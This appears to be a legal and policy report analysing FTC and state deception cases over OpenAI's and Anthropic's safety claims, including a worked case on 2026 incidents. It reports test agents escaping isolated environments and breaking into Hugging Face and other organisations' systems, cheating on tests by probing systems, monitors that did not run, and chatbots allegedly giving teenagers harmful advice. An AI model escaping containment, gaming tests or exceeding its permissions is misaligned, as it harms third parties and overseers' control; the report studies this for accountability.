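Anthropic's stock-market filing supports part of this account. Almazora reports that the company disclosed that the FTC wanted material on consumer protection, privacy, data protection, and product safety and security. A company can be sued over false statements in such a filing, so this list is probably reliable. The filing doesn't confirm the request for marketing materials, the part that matters most for a deception case.

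#### Testimony from executives

Curi's source also said that the FTC planned to make top AI executives testify. An FTC spokesperson soon confirmed part of this, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026). The spokesperson said that the agency had sent demands for testimony to Anthropic executives on 26 October. Individuals at other AI companies had also received such demands, the spokesperson said, but did not name them.

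Executives testify in FTC investigations under oath and in private, usually with a lawyer present. The FTC can ask what the company meant by a phrase such as "external testing", who approved the phrase and what that person knew about the tests. An admission that the company wanted parents to feel reassured, for example, could help prove materiality. Testimony is less useful for showing whether a test took place, since a chief executive may know only what the safety team reported.

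Anthropic had warned investors that it would probably continue to attract disproportionate government scrutiny, and Curi thought the demand for testimony appeared to confirm this. The evidence of disproportionate scrutiny is thin so far, because OpenAI received a CID on the same day as Anthropic and people at other companies also have to testify. Anthropic told investors that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to its models' design.

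#### Outside evaluators

The investigation also involves METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests the abilities of AI models. It is unclear whether the FTC suspects METR of breaking the law or only wants its evidence. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) describes METR as under investigation. Constantin also counts it among the labs covered by the investigation, but the only specific step that article reports, citing CBS News, is a plan to request information from METR. Curi's unnamed source said in October that demands to outside AI organisations would follow later. The FTC has since said that it will send more demands, but it did not name METR.

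The FTC could demand METR's records whether or not it could sue METR for deception. The FTC may lack the power to bring a deception case against a genuine charity, but it can send a civil investigative demand (CID) to any person or organisation likely to have relevant evidence. An evaluator's files would show what the developer allowed it to test, how long it had and whether anyone asked it to remove a finding. The FTC accused the weapons-scanner company Evolv of interfering in this way with a supposedly independent report.

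Demanding those files could reduce outside evaluators' access to unreleased models. Evaluators depend on developers for that access, and a developer might share less with an evaluator whose notes could end up at the FTC. Small nonprofits also have fewer lawyers than OpenAI to respond to a demand. The agency could reduce both problems by asking for contracts, test dates and drafts exchanged with the developer, but not the evaluator's other research.

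#### What the chairman has said

Walker (2026) reports in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* that Ferguson has accused AI companies of trying to panic Americans into supporting rules that would create a regulatory "moat" against smaller competitors. In a case over a broken safety promise, the FTC would instead allege that a company had exaggerated its precautions. A company could exaggerate both the danger and its precautions, but a defence lawyer would probably quote the remark to suggest that the chairman disliked the companies before he had seen their records. The remark alone would probably not stop a court from enforcing a demand.

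As of early December 2026, the FTC does not appear to have announced any further step, and neither company is known to have petitioned against the demand it received.

### Which demand is better suited to a deception case

In 2023 OpenAI had made few specific safety promises that the FTC could compare with its records. It had published a system card for GPT-4, but it did not agree to the White House commitments until a week after the demand became public, and it published the first version of its Preparedness Framework that December. The FTC could compare OpenAI's privacy practices with its privacy policy, as it had done with other companies for years, but a safety case would have had to rely mostly on OpenAI's general statements about care and responsibility.

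By October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had each published several versions of a safety framework and many system cards, and both had signed the Joint Commitment. The FTC now has far more specific statements to check, and incidents to check them against. Each incident has a date, so investigators can ask what the company was telling customers that day and what its staff already knew.

If Curi's source is right, the new demands also cover two kinds of evidence that a deception case needs, because marketing materials show what customers read and records of safeguards show whether it was true. The 2023 demand covered both too, and its known wording is better in some respects because it expressly included marketing to business customers and research into consumer understanding, which would help the FTC prove materiality. No report indicates whether the FTC asked for either in 2026.

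It is also unclear whether "marketing materials" includes safety frameworks, answers to corporate customers' questionnaires, or the Joint Commitment. FTC demands often define their terms broadly, and more than 50 pages is long enough to include detailed definitions. But if the FTC asked only for advertisements, it could get a full record of the incidents without any statement specific enough for those incidents to contradict.

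A state subpoena shows how an investigator can avoid this problem. In August 2026 the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) sent OpenAI a subpoena, since made public, about OpenAI's July intrusion into Hugging Face. The subpoena defined the intrusion partly by citing OpenAI's blog post as it stood on 6 August, so a later edit could not change the subject of the request. It also defined "OpenAI" to include the nonprofit foundation and five other entities, along with their employees and board members. An FTC demand written the same way would prevent arguments about which version of a safety framework, or which part of the company, it covered.

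The two halves of the 2026 investigation could still lead to different cases. Incident records might show that a company secured its test environments badly and harmed somebody else, which would support an unfairness case. To bring a deception case, the FTC has to connect those records to something the company told its customers.

### The records that would settle a safety claim

Developers save numbered versions of a model as they train it. To check a company's claim that it tested a model before release, the FTC would compare the version in the test logs with the version customers received. If the company kept training the model after the last test, the claim may be true of the tested version but not of the released one. Engineers keep these records for their own work, so the evidence should exist unless somebody has deleted it.

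Records of the decision to release a model are just as important. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews safeguards and makes recommendations to the company's leaders. If the group made its recommendation on a high-risk model two days after the launch, OpenAI would find it hard to claim that it had assessed the safeguards first. Emails about the launch schedule could show whether the tests had any chance of delaying it. In July 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had squeezed the testing of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a launch date. OpenAI said it had not cut corners. An investigator could resolve much of that disagreement by comparing the test logs with the launch schedule.

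To check claims about outside testing, the FTC would want the contract, the invoices and the access logs, which show when the testers first connected to the model and how many hours they spent on it. It could also compare the testers' draft report with the published one. If it requested the same correspondence from the developer and the testers, it could see whether either had left anything out.

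In July 2023 OpenAI promised that over the next four years it would devote 20% of the computing power it had already secured to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. *Fortune* reported in May 2024, citing unnamed sources, that the team responsible had never received anything close to that share. OpenAI's records of how it allocated its chips would show whether the report was true. But they would not show that ChatGPT subscribers cared about the promise, and the four years had not run out when OpenAI disbanded the team.

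Drafts of the claim may be the most revealing documents. For example, a safety researcher might have written "we only did this for two of the five models" in the margin of a draft system card, and a manager might have deleted the comment. The FTC could use that exchange to prove that the claim was false and that the company knew it. Drafts could also help the company if they showed that staff had checked each sentence against the test results.

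Missing records would not necessarily protect a developer. A company that advertised a test result but kept no record of the test would struggle to show that it had a reasonable basis for the claim. However, if the FTC had to prove that a test never happened, the lack of records would be weaker evidence than an email admitting that the company never ran it. The FTC could fill some gaps by interviewing former employees, who often know which tests the company skipped.

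### What privilege and trade secrecy could keep back

Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a company and its lawyers made to get or give legal advice, but not the underlying facts, as the Supreme Court explained in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981). A developer could withhold a lawyer's memo on whether "rigorously tested" was a risky phrase, but could not withhold the test results by attaching them to the memo. The developer must also give the FTC a list of the documents it is withholding and the reasons, so the staff can challenge doubtful claims of privilege.

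The hardest disputes would probably concern incident reports. After a serious failure, companies often have their lawyers hire the investigators, so they can argue that the report was prepared for litigation. Capital One tried this after a 2019 data breach, when the security firm Mandiant investigated under the direction of the bank's lawyers. In 2020, a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank to hand over the report. Mandiant was already under contract for this kind of work, and the bank had shared the report with about 50 employees, four regulators and an accountant. The court concluded that Capital One would have commissioned a similar report even without a lawsuit. An AI developer that investigates every incident as part of its published safety policy would face the same difficulty.

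Developers might also argue that frank internal reviews deserve their own legal protection, because staff will write less honestly if they expect regulators to read them. The argument has some merit, since everyone would be worse off if safety teams stopped writing down their doubts. But courts have been unwilling to accept it when a government agency demands the documents. In *FTC v. TRW* (1980), a federal appeals court refused to let a credit-reporting company withhold a study of its own system from the FTC on this ground.

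Trade secrecy gives a developer much less protection against the FTC than against the public. A company cannot refuse a CID just because the answer would reveal how it trains its models. But the FTC may not publish trade secrets, and it must generally warn a company before disclosing material the company has marked confidential. If the case reached court, the developer could ask the judge to seal the sensitive parts, so the public might read a complaint with the test scores blacked out.

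Some safety records are dangerous as well as valuable. If a developer tests whether its model can help make a bioweapon, the full transcript could contain instructions that neither the developer nor the FTC would want on an ordinary office computer. Tests for nuclear risks may involve classified information, which a developer cannot lawfully give to FTC staff who lack security clearance. Anthropic, for example, has worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration to test what Claude knows about nuclear weapons. The FTC would rarely need the dangerous details, though. To check a promise to test every model before release, it could ask for the date of each test, the model version and the name of the person who signed off on the result.

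## Safety claims about companion chatbots and children

Chatbots for young people are the closest test so far of a deception case over AI safety. The developer makes its claims directly to the people who decide whether to use the product, some of whom pay for it, and the alleged victim is often a child in the same household. The evidence is also much easier to get than the transcript of a bioweapons test, because the conversations are on the family's own devices and the promises are on web pages the developer wrote for parents. The FTC has studied these products but does not appear to have sued anyone over them, though nine states have sued OpenAI.

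### The FTC's 2025 study

A companion chatbot imitates a friend, confidant or romantic partner. The FTC (2025) announced in September 2025 that it had voted 3–0 to send 6(b) orders about these chatbots to seven companies: Alphabet, Character Technologies (which makes Character.AI), Instagram, its parent Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI.

The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* gave each company 45 days to explain how it tested its chatbots for harm before and after release, how it enforced its age limits, and how it made money from users' engagement. Each company also had to describe what it told users and parents about possible harms, both in advertising and in formal disclosures. Bitdefender's *FTC Demands Answers from AI ‘Companion’ Makers on Kids’ Safety* adds that the FTC asked for examples of the chatbots' output on sensitive topics and statistics on sensitive conversations involving minors.

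These answers could be very useful in a deception case, because the FTC would have both a company's reassurances to parents and the company's own count of troubling conversations. The question about money could also help the FTC show that managers knew about the danger, if they had rejected a safeguard because it would shorten conversations.

A month before the study began, Reuters published extracts from Meta's internal rules for its chatbots, which allowed "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passage. If a company told parents that its chatbots were suitable for children, a document like that would be strong evidence that the claim was false.

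The FTC had reasons to choose a study over an investigation. DLA Piper's *AI companion bots* (2025) notes that Commissioner Melissa Holyoak had already called for a market study of how the chatbots might affect children's mental health. A study also let the agency question seven competitors without accusing any of them. Chairman Andrew Ferguson said he wanted to protect children while keeping the United States a leader in a "new and exciting industry".

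Ferguson may also have had legal doubts. In January 2025, days before he became chairman, the FTC referred a complaint about Snap's My AI chatbot to the Justice Department, citing alleged risks to young users. Ferguson objected that the complaint misread Section 5 and conflicted with the First Amendment. The FTC did not publish the complaint, so it is unclear whether the agency alleged deception. The Justice Department does not appear to have filed the complaint.

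As of early December 2026, the FTC does not appear to have published a report from the 2025 study or brought a case against any of the seven companies over a companion chatbot. DiResta's August review of the agency's AI cases includes no such case. That means little, because 6(b) studies are often slow. The FTC sent orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024. It could also open an investigation into one of the seven companies before finishing the report.

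### Florida's complaint against OpenAI

The state suits better show what a deception case would look like. Florida sued first, on 1 June 2026, naming five OpenAI entities and the chief executive, Sam Altman. The filing runs to 83 pages, according to *ChatGPT creators knew product would cause harm, Florida argues in lawsuit* (Waagmeester, 2026). It begins by quoting the line "Built with safety in mind" from OpenAI's page on parental controls, and the state's lawyers reply, "Not so."

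Florida's complaint quotes many other statements from OpenAI's website, advertisements and social media posts. The table lists four of them, with the facts Florida cites against each statement and the difficulty it would raise in court.

| OpenAI's statement | What Florida sets against it | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Parental controls are "built with safety in mind" | Parents get no alerts unless they link their account to their child's | A product can be built with safety in mind and still have gaps |
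| ChatGPT "helps keep teens safe by default" | The free version does not verify anyone's age | OpenAI may protect teenagers without verifying their ages |
| GPT-5 is like a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket" | AI assistants made errors in about 45% of answers about the news | The boast is probably puffery, and the study covered several companies' products |
| Posts present ChatGPT as a help with managing healthcare | A Texas teenager died after ChatGPT allegedly told him that a drug combination was safe | The posts may not have covered advice about recreational drugs |

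Much of Florida's evidence concerns chatbots in general. For example, the state cites a simulation in which chatbots supported, 90% of the time, a depressed teenager's plan to stay in her bedroom for a month. OpenAI's lawyers will ask how ChatGPT itself responded. A test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate is more useful because its researchers posed as teenagers and talked to ChatGPT. They found that it typically gave a brief warning and then detailed plans for things like drug use or severe dieting.

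Timing is also a problem. Florida describes the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself in April 2025 after long conversations in which ChatGPT allegedly helped him plan his suicide. OpenAI introduced parental controls that September. His death is strong evidence that ChatGPT was dangerous for him, but it can't prove that a later statement about the controls was false. Florida would need evidence of failures that happened while the controls were in place.

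The state's allegations about how the controls work are more promising. Florida alleges that parents who have linked their accounts get alerts only in "limited situations" and cannot ask to see what their child has told ChatGPT. People can also use ChatGPT without linking any accounts. A parent who read "safe by default" might reasonably expect protection without setting anything up. OpenAI can answer that some safeguards apply automatically to accounts it believes belong to teenagers, and that in January 2026 it began using software to estimate users' ages. The dispute would then be about how often that software mistakes a teenager for an adult, which OpenAI's records might show.

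Florida wants the court to stop OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe and from collecting minors' data without parental consent, according to the privacy group EPIC. The trade site PPC Land reported that the state also seeks penalties of up to $10,000 per violation and the profits from the alleged misconduct. Florida asked for a temporary injunction on 28 September, and Digital Policy Alert (2026) listed the request as still under deliberation.

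### The eight suits of October 2026

Eight more attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October, the day the FTC sent its demands to OpenAI and Anthropic. Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate complaints in their own courts. All but Arizona have Republican attorneys general, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), so a similar FTC case would not obviously break with the chairman's party.

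The Arkansas suit against OpenAI, case number 23cv-26-2984, is in Faulkner County. According to *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety* (Stan, 2026), the 73-page complaint names eight OpenAI companies and relies on the state's laws against deceptive trade practices and on children's and teenagers' online privacy. Arkansas alleges that OpenAI sold ChatGPT as safe and suitable for teenagers although it knew of serious risks. Contrary to that claim of safety, the state alleges, the chatbot encouraged suicide and self-harm, fed users' delusions, gave bad medical advice and helped people plan violence.

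The other states similarly allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and to imitate compassion, which earned users' trust and made its bad advice more dangerous (Stanciuc, 2026, *'OpenAI is hurting kids'*). Arizona also alleges that the chatbot sometimes discouraged teenagers from sharing personal information with their parents. An agreeable design makes reassuring advertising more misleading if it leads a lonely teenager to rely on whatever the chatbot says, though the design isn't deceptive in itself.

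Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that the states accuse OpenAI of misleading people into thinking that ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing. This is the allegation most relevant to other kinds of AI safety. "Adequate" is a matter of opinion, so the states' chances may depend on whether OpenAI made more specific public claims about its tests, such as who ran them or how long they took.

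The states are asking for civil penalties, damages and changes to how ChatGPT works. Arkansas wants a fine of $10,000 for every violation, and twice that if the victim was elderly or disabled. If a court treated every misled user as a separate violation, the fines for 100,000 users would total at least $1 billion, although judges often have discretion to award much less. Arkansas also wants the court to stop OpenAI from testing its most advanced models until outside monitors confirm that its safeguards work.

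#### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI responded that ChatGPT is for people aged 13 and over, and that anyone under 18 needs permission from a parent or guardian. The company also pointed to safeguards that reduce teenagers' exposure to content about self-harm, violence and eating disorders, according to *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026). OpenAI said that nearly nine in ten teenage users use ChatGPT for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on it.

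These figures are a weak defence. An average of 15 minutes could include a few teenagers who talk to ChatGPT for hours, and the states worry most about them. The permission rule works only to the extent that OpenAI enforces it.

OpenAI also described its protections for young people as "industry-leading" and added that no system can be perfect. That admission would help the company more if it had appeared next to the reassurances on its pages for parents. "Industry-leading" is probably puffery by itself, but in the same sentence OpenAI made a claim that an investigator could check, that many other AI products lack these protections.

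OpenAI's best argument may be that it has changed the product. In August 2026 it introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with stronger protections around subjects like suicide and sexual conversations. Fortune notes that the states' allegations may all predate that launch. OpenAI could still owe penalties for an old deception, but a court has less reason to order changes that a company has already made. The states doubt that the new version is any safer. Common Sense Media, a group that reviews children's media, reported in October that some of the new version's protections did not work as intended.

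#### Earlier cases against other companies

Kentucky brought a consumer protection suit against Character.AI, accusing it of exposing children to dangerous technology. Bloomberg Government predicted in *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* that other states could adapt the complaint to their own laws. According to the Arkansas Attorney General's *Attorney General Griffin Announces Lawsuit Against Google, YouTube, and Parent Company Alphabet*, Arkansas also used its deceptive trade practices law against YouTube, alleging that the company deceived users and parents about how safe its platforms were for young people.

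Social media cases have gone further. New Mexico won a $375 million jury award against Meta over child safety in March 2026, as CyberMaterial reported, and in August Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state. Child-safety cases against technology companies can therefore succeed, but these results don't settle what a chatbot developer's promises mean. None of the nine state cases against OpenAI appears to have reached a judgment.

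### How the state claims compare with Section 5

Many state consumer protection laws are based partly on the FTC Act. Florida's requires courts to give "great weight" to FTC and federal court interpretations of Section 5, and Arizona's lets courts use them as a guide. A Florida judge who ruled on "safe by default" would therefore be answering much the same question as a judge in an FTC case. The ruling would not bind a federal court, but FTC lawyers would read it.

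The state cases vary most in strength on the first element of deception, a statement or omission likely to mislead. A false statement about which accounts get safeguards would easily satisfy it. "Built with safety in mind" is a much weaker basis for a claim, unless a court accepts that it implies something definite, such as tests with teenage users. The states can also rely on omissions. Florida complains that OpenAI's advertisements do not disclose that ChatGPT makes mistakes, and a parent might reasonably make a similar complaint about alerts that cover only limited situations.

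The FTC would judge OpenAI's claims from the perspective of a reasonable parent or teenager, because OpenAI addressed them directly. Few parents know how a language model works, and a teenager may be more inclined than an adult to trust a chatbot that seems to care. That would make it harder for OpenAI to rely on a system card or warnings in its terms of use.

Materiality should also be fairly easy to prove, since the claims concern a child's health and safety. A parent who learned that the safeguards often failed could turn on the controls, supervise the child or delete the app.

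A company's knowledge matters more under some state laws than under Section 5. One of the main provisions of Arkansas's deceptive trade practices law prohibits "knowingly" making certain false representations. This may be why the state's attorney general, Tim Griffin, emphasised that OpenAI knew about ChatGPT's risks. The FTC could bring a deception case without proving that OpenAI knew, so its case could still succeed even if Arkansas lost on that issue.

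Florida also alleges unfairness, in words that closely follow the Section 5 test. The facts fit that test unusually well, because children are worse than adults at avoiding harm and their parents may not see the conversations. OpenAI would presumably stress how ChatGPT helps the many teenagers who study with it. A court would have to weigh those benefits against a small number of terrible injuries, unless it instead asked whether OpenAI could have prevented the injuries without losing the benefits.

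The states have also alleged a public nuisance, meaning harm to public health or safety. Section 5 has no equivalent, so if a state won only on that ground, the FTC would learn little about its own chances.

In a case about children, the FTC could also use the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, which requires online services that knowingly collect personal information from children under 13 to get a parent's consent. The FTC can seek civil penalties for a first violation. Florida accuses OpenAI of ignoring this requirement. A privacy charge would not prove that OpenAI had lied about safety, but the threat of penalties might persuade the company to settle both the privacy and deception charges. The FTC has no similar rule against a developer that breaks a promise about bioweapons testing.

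### From teenagers to catastrophic risk

Some states are trying to extend consumer protection law from chatbots to severe risks. In August 2026, 15 states wrote to OpenAI about its agents' intrusion into Hugging Face, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). The Alabama Attorney General is investigating whether OpenAI violated the state's deceptive trade practices law and other laws. The October suits cite the same incident as well as the harm to teenagers.

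Combining concerns about self-harm advice and cyberattacks helps the states in one respect. If OpenAI told customers that it tested its models thoroughly before release, a court could apply the same reasoning to missing tests for either risk. The FTC could use that reasoning too, but only if the developer's statements covered both kinds of test.

Safety claims on a page for parents usually don't cover how a developer controls its experimental agents. A parent who reads that ChatGPT is safe for teenagers will think about what it might say to their child. Few would take it as a claim that OpenAI can keep experimental agents inside a test environment. The agents that reached Hugging Face were running a security test, so the incident shows little about the product on a teenager's phone. An FTC complaint that relied on the parents' page to challenge OpenAI's control of its agents would probably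 fail at the first element of deception.

Injury from a catastrophic risk is also much harder to present to a court than harm to a teenager, where a judge can read the conversations and hear from the parents. Idaho's complaint refers to "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse", which may prove right but is hard to connect to anything an Idaho subscriber bought. Deception under Section 5 doesn't require an actual injury, so the FTC could in principle sue before a catastrophe. It would still need to show that a promise about catastrophic risk mattered to customers, which the states can largely take for granted when the promise is about children.

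The same gap affects the relief Arkansas is seeking. If OpenAI misled parents about its safeguards, an order to correct its advertising and fix the safeguards would be a natural remedy. The state also wants to ban OpenAI from building models that can improve themselves until it shows that they will act in line with human values. A judge might find that request sensible but see no connection between it and a misleading statement about teenagers. Arkansas would have a better chance of winning the ban through its public nuisance claim, or by proving a separate false statement about those models.

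The state cases could be most useful to the FTC on claims about outside experts. OpenAI said in its response to the October suits that external experts review its policies and its models' behaviour. If a developer made a similar claim on its sales page, the FTC could check it the same way whether the experts reviewed its models for dangerous advice to teenagers or for help with a biological weapon.

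## A worked case: the 2026 agent incidents set against published safety claims

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computer systems during tests. Both companies have made public claims about security, so this section uses the incidents as an exercise to show how a deception case would work on real facts. Constantin reported that the FTC is examining whether the companies broke the FTC Act, but as of early December 2026 no agency or court appears to have found that either did.

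### What OpenAI disclosed

On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face during an internal test of their hacking ability. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol, its new flagship, and a more capable research model that it never intended to release. OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse hacking tasks to measure what they could do. They were supposed to stay in an isolated environment, but they got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test.

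Hugging Face had described the intrusion five days earlier in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), without knowing who was responsible. The intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with the models it hosts for the public. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to find out whether the intrusion had affected its data. Three days later, OpenAI discovered that its own agents had carried out the intrusion.

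OpenAI published a longer account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on 26 August. It acknowledged that in late May an internal team had seen agents using the internet without permission. A monitoring tool raised another alert on 27 June, but the test continued, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. In early July the agents caused an outage, and OpenAI's security team fixed the weaknesses it knew about. The people leading that response did not understand the significance of what their colleagues had seen in May. Testing resumed, and the agents breached Hugging Face within days.

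According to *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal, an independent researcher later discovered that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face users' accounts by 13 May and apparently used them to test the site's defences. Neither the researchers nor OpenAI found evidence that this was part of the July intrusion. OpenAI said it had already disclosed the 13 May event, but the researchers thought the activity went beyond what it had described. An investigator would also want to know how the agents reached Hugging Face that day, because the first unintended internet access in OpenAI's published timeline is on 26 May. The agents may have had permission to use the internet for a different task.

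The most damaging report came from the *New York Times* on 29 September. Marcus (2026) reproduces its opening paragraphs in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*. Two employees had emailed top executives months before the incident, worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. According to the employees, OpenAI added no security measures in response.

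Senator Josh Hawley has opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach and called its leadership's decisions "reckless" (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*). In August, 15 state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI, telling it to preserve all its records of the breach, including notes that an agent had left itself about escaping its controls (Stan, 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*). Neither the inquiry nor the letter is a finding, but the letter would make it hard for OpenAI to explain any missing records to the FTC.

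### What Anthropic disclosed

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, which Anthropic published on 30 July 2026, reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations, starting in April. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding with an outside testing partner.

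One model got into a database containing several hundred rows of a real company's data and continued after it had identified the company as real in its written reasoning. Another put malicious software online, and 15 real systems ran it. The newest of the three models broke into a company's application but stopped when it found evidence that the target was real. When Anthropic published its account, it had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

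### A specific claim about security controls

The statement used in this case comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance*, posted on 10 December 2025. OpenAI was explaining how it would handle models that might be useful to hackers, and wrote that it was relying on "a combination of access controls, infrastructure hardening, egress controls, and monitoring". Egress controls restrict what a computer can send to outside networks.

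Security specialists and business customers were the readers most likely to care about that sentence. OpenAI also used the post to promote Aardvark, its tool for finding software flaws, so a court would probably treat the post as commercial speech. The table shows how the statement would fare on each point the FTC must prove.

| Element | Evidence for the FTC | OpenAI's defence | Strength of the FTC's case |
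|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI made a factual claim | The sentence names four kinds of control, in the present tense | It gives no standard that the controls must meet | Strong |
| A reasonable customer would apply it to internal tests | OpenAI wrote that it was "planning and evaluating" on the assumption that each new model could be dangerous | The sentence comes under the heading "Mitigating malicious uses" | Fairly weak |
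| It was false or misleading | OpenAI's monitors did not run on the tests that led to the intrusion | OpenAI had the other controls, and it monitored much of its other work | Moderate, but only if the claim covered internal tests |
| It was material | It was an express claim, and a publication for IT buyers quoted it | The incident did not affect customers' data or the product | Moderate for business customers, weak for ordinary subscribers |

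FTC staff would start with OpenAI's systems for monitoring a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. OpenAI wrote in its August account that it had invested heavily in these systems, but that they did not run on the tests in question. It also calculated that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. Staff would then cite the December post, in which OpenAI described its safeguards as ensuring that emerging threats are "identified and blocked quickly". But about seven weeks passed between the first signs in late May and the alert on 19 July that led OpenAI to its own agents.

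OpenAI's lawyers would reply that the FTC had misread the post, which was about people who might misuse OpenAI's products. A customer reading it would have pictured a criminal asking ChatGPT for help with an attack, not research models in a laboratory. OpenAI had also warned in the same passage that no system could completely prevent misuse without severely limiting defensive work. The lawyers could add that the isolated test environment was itself an egress control, so OpenAI had one in place, though it failed because the agents found flaws that nobody had known about.

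The lawyers have the better argument about what the post meant. The FTC could strengthen its position by citing a different post, on the security of early agent products such as Operator, in which OpenAI wrote that it was implementing monitoring "to quickly detect and mitigate unintended or harmful behaviors". That wording covers an agent that misbehaves without anyone asking it to, as happened in July. But this post, too, is about products, and "implementing" suggests that the work was unfinished.

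The staff could also show that OpenAI knew its models might try to break out of their environments. On 1 July one of its engineers gave a public talk about protecting against this, according to The Stack, a technology news site. He warned that a model might try to take control of a system because it was "overzealous". The talk would also help the company, because he made clear that escape was still possible.

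Timing is another difficulty. The sentence describes OpenAI's practice in December 2025, but the monitors were missing from tests in the summer of 2026. The post is still on OpenAI's website, so the FTC could argue, as it did about Gateway's old privacy policy, that the claim was false for as long as the company left it there. A court might be less willing to accept that argument for a dated blog post than for a policy that customers expect to be current.

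#### Whether it affected a purchase

The December statement reached publications that some business customers read. ITPro, which covers technology for people who manage and buy it, quoted the sentence about the four controls word for word. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Warns New Models Pose ‘High’ Cybersecurity Risk* (2025), written for the insurance industry, paraphrased that sentence the day after OpenAI published it. ITPro's article is better evidence than most press coverage because it used OpenAI's own words.

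That still doesn't show that anyone bought ChatGPT because of it. A company choosing an AI supplier cares most about its own data, and OpenAI reported that the incident had not affected customer data or how its products worked. The FTC would answer that the agents had also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's research infrastructure, and that a careful buyer would want to know whether a supplier could control its own software. After Anthropic's disclosure, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler published an alert for organisations that use AI agents. The alert suggests its lawyers expected business clients to be interested, but it is weak evidence about what those clients had bought or why.

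To resolve this, the FTC would need OpenAI's sales records. If the sales team pasted the December sentence into answers to customers' security questionnaires, the FTC would have a statement made directly to buyers. Records from August and September would show whether customers cancelled or asked for new contract terms after learning about the incident. The FTC would also need a list of the tests OpenAI was monitoring in December 2025, and drafts of the sentence showing what its writer meant by "monitoring".

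### A general claim about safety

In the same December post, OpenAI wrote, "Our models are designed and trained to operate safely". On its own, that is close to puffery, because every AI developer would say the same and "safely" has no fixed meaning. But OpenAI followed the sentence with details of how it trains models to refuse harmful requests, and specifics can turn a slogan into a factual claim, as they did for Papa John's.

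The FTC might argue that the sentence implied that OpenAI did not knowingly train its models in ways that made them dangerous. OpenAI's August account gives the argument some support. During a training run that contributed to the research model, the agents increasingly cheated by probing the systems around them, and the training reinforced the habit. The Stack cites a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had been warned that its training approach could lead to this sort of hacking incident.

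OpenAI has several good replies. A customer would take "our models" to mean the ones on sale, but OpenAI never planned to sell the research model that did most of the damage, and it trained that model months after the post. OpenAI also found that adding ChatGPT's usual instructions and software made the models more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in that test.

That last result is useful evidence that the product was safer than the research model, but OpenAI measured it after the incident, so the result could not have been the basis for a claim the company made in December. The first reply is also incomplete, because GPT-5.6 Sol took part. Some of its agents repeated one of the break-in methods and copied private test data into a public dataset.

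Even so, the FTC would probably lose a case based on this sentence. It would have to persuade a court that nine vague words imply a promise about training, then show that customers understood them that way. A survey might find that most people took the sentence to mean that ChatGPT would not help them build a bomb. The sentence would be more useful as background to a charge based on something firmer.

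### The system card published that week

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) is dated 9 July, two days before the agents first got into Hugging Face's servers. It reported that GPT-5.6 Sol and a smaller model, Terra, had been "unable to carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks against hardened targets" in testing. At first sight, the events of the following week contradict this result almost exactly.

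These facts don't make OpenAI's statement false, however. It describes the results of tests that OpenAI had already run, and nothing in the company's later accounts suggests that it misreported them. The research model, not GPT-5.6 Sol, led the intrusion. Lawyers could dispute whether Hugging Face was a "hardened target". OpenAI also disclosed in the card that GPT-5.6 was more likely than its predecessor to go beyond what users had asked for, although it described the rates as low.

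A theory based on omission is more promising. By 9 July, an OpenAI team had known for over a month that models in testing were reaching the internet without permission. If the card was written with knowledge that GPT-5.6 had done this but left it out, it could have given customers too reassuring a picture of how the model behaved. If the known incidents involved only research models, the omission would matter much less.

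Any such deception was also brief. On 21 July, OpenAI named GPT-5.6 Sol as one of the models responsible, so the affected customers would mainly be those who had signed up in the previous 12 days. The FTC could request the contracts OpenAI signed in that period and find out which of those customers had read the card.

### Anthropic's claim about its released models

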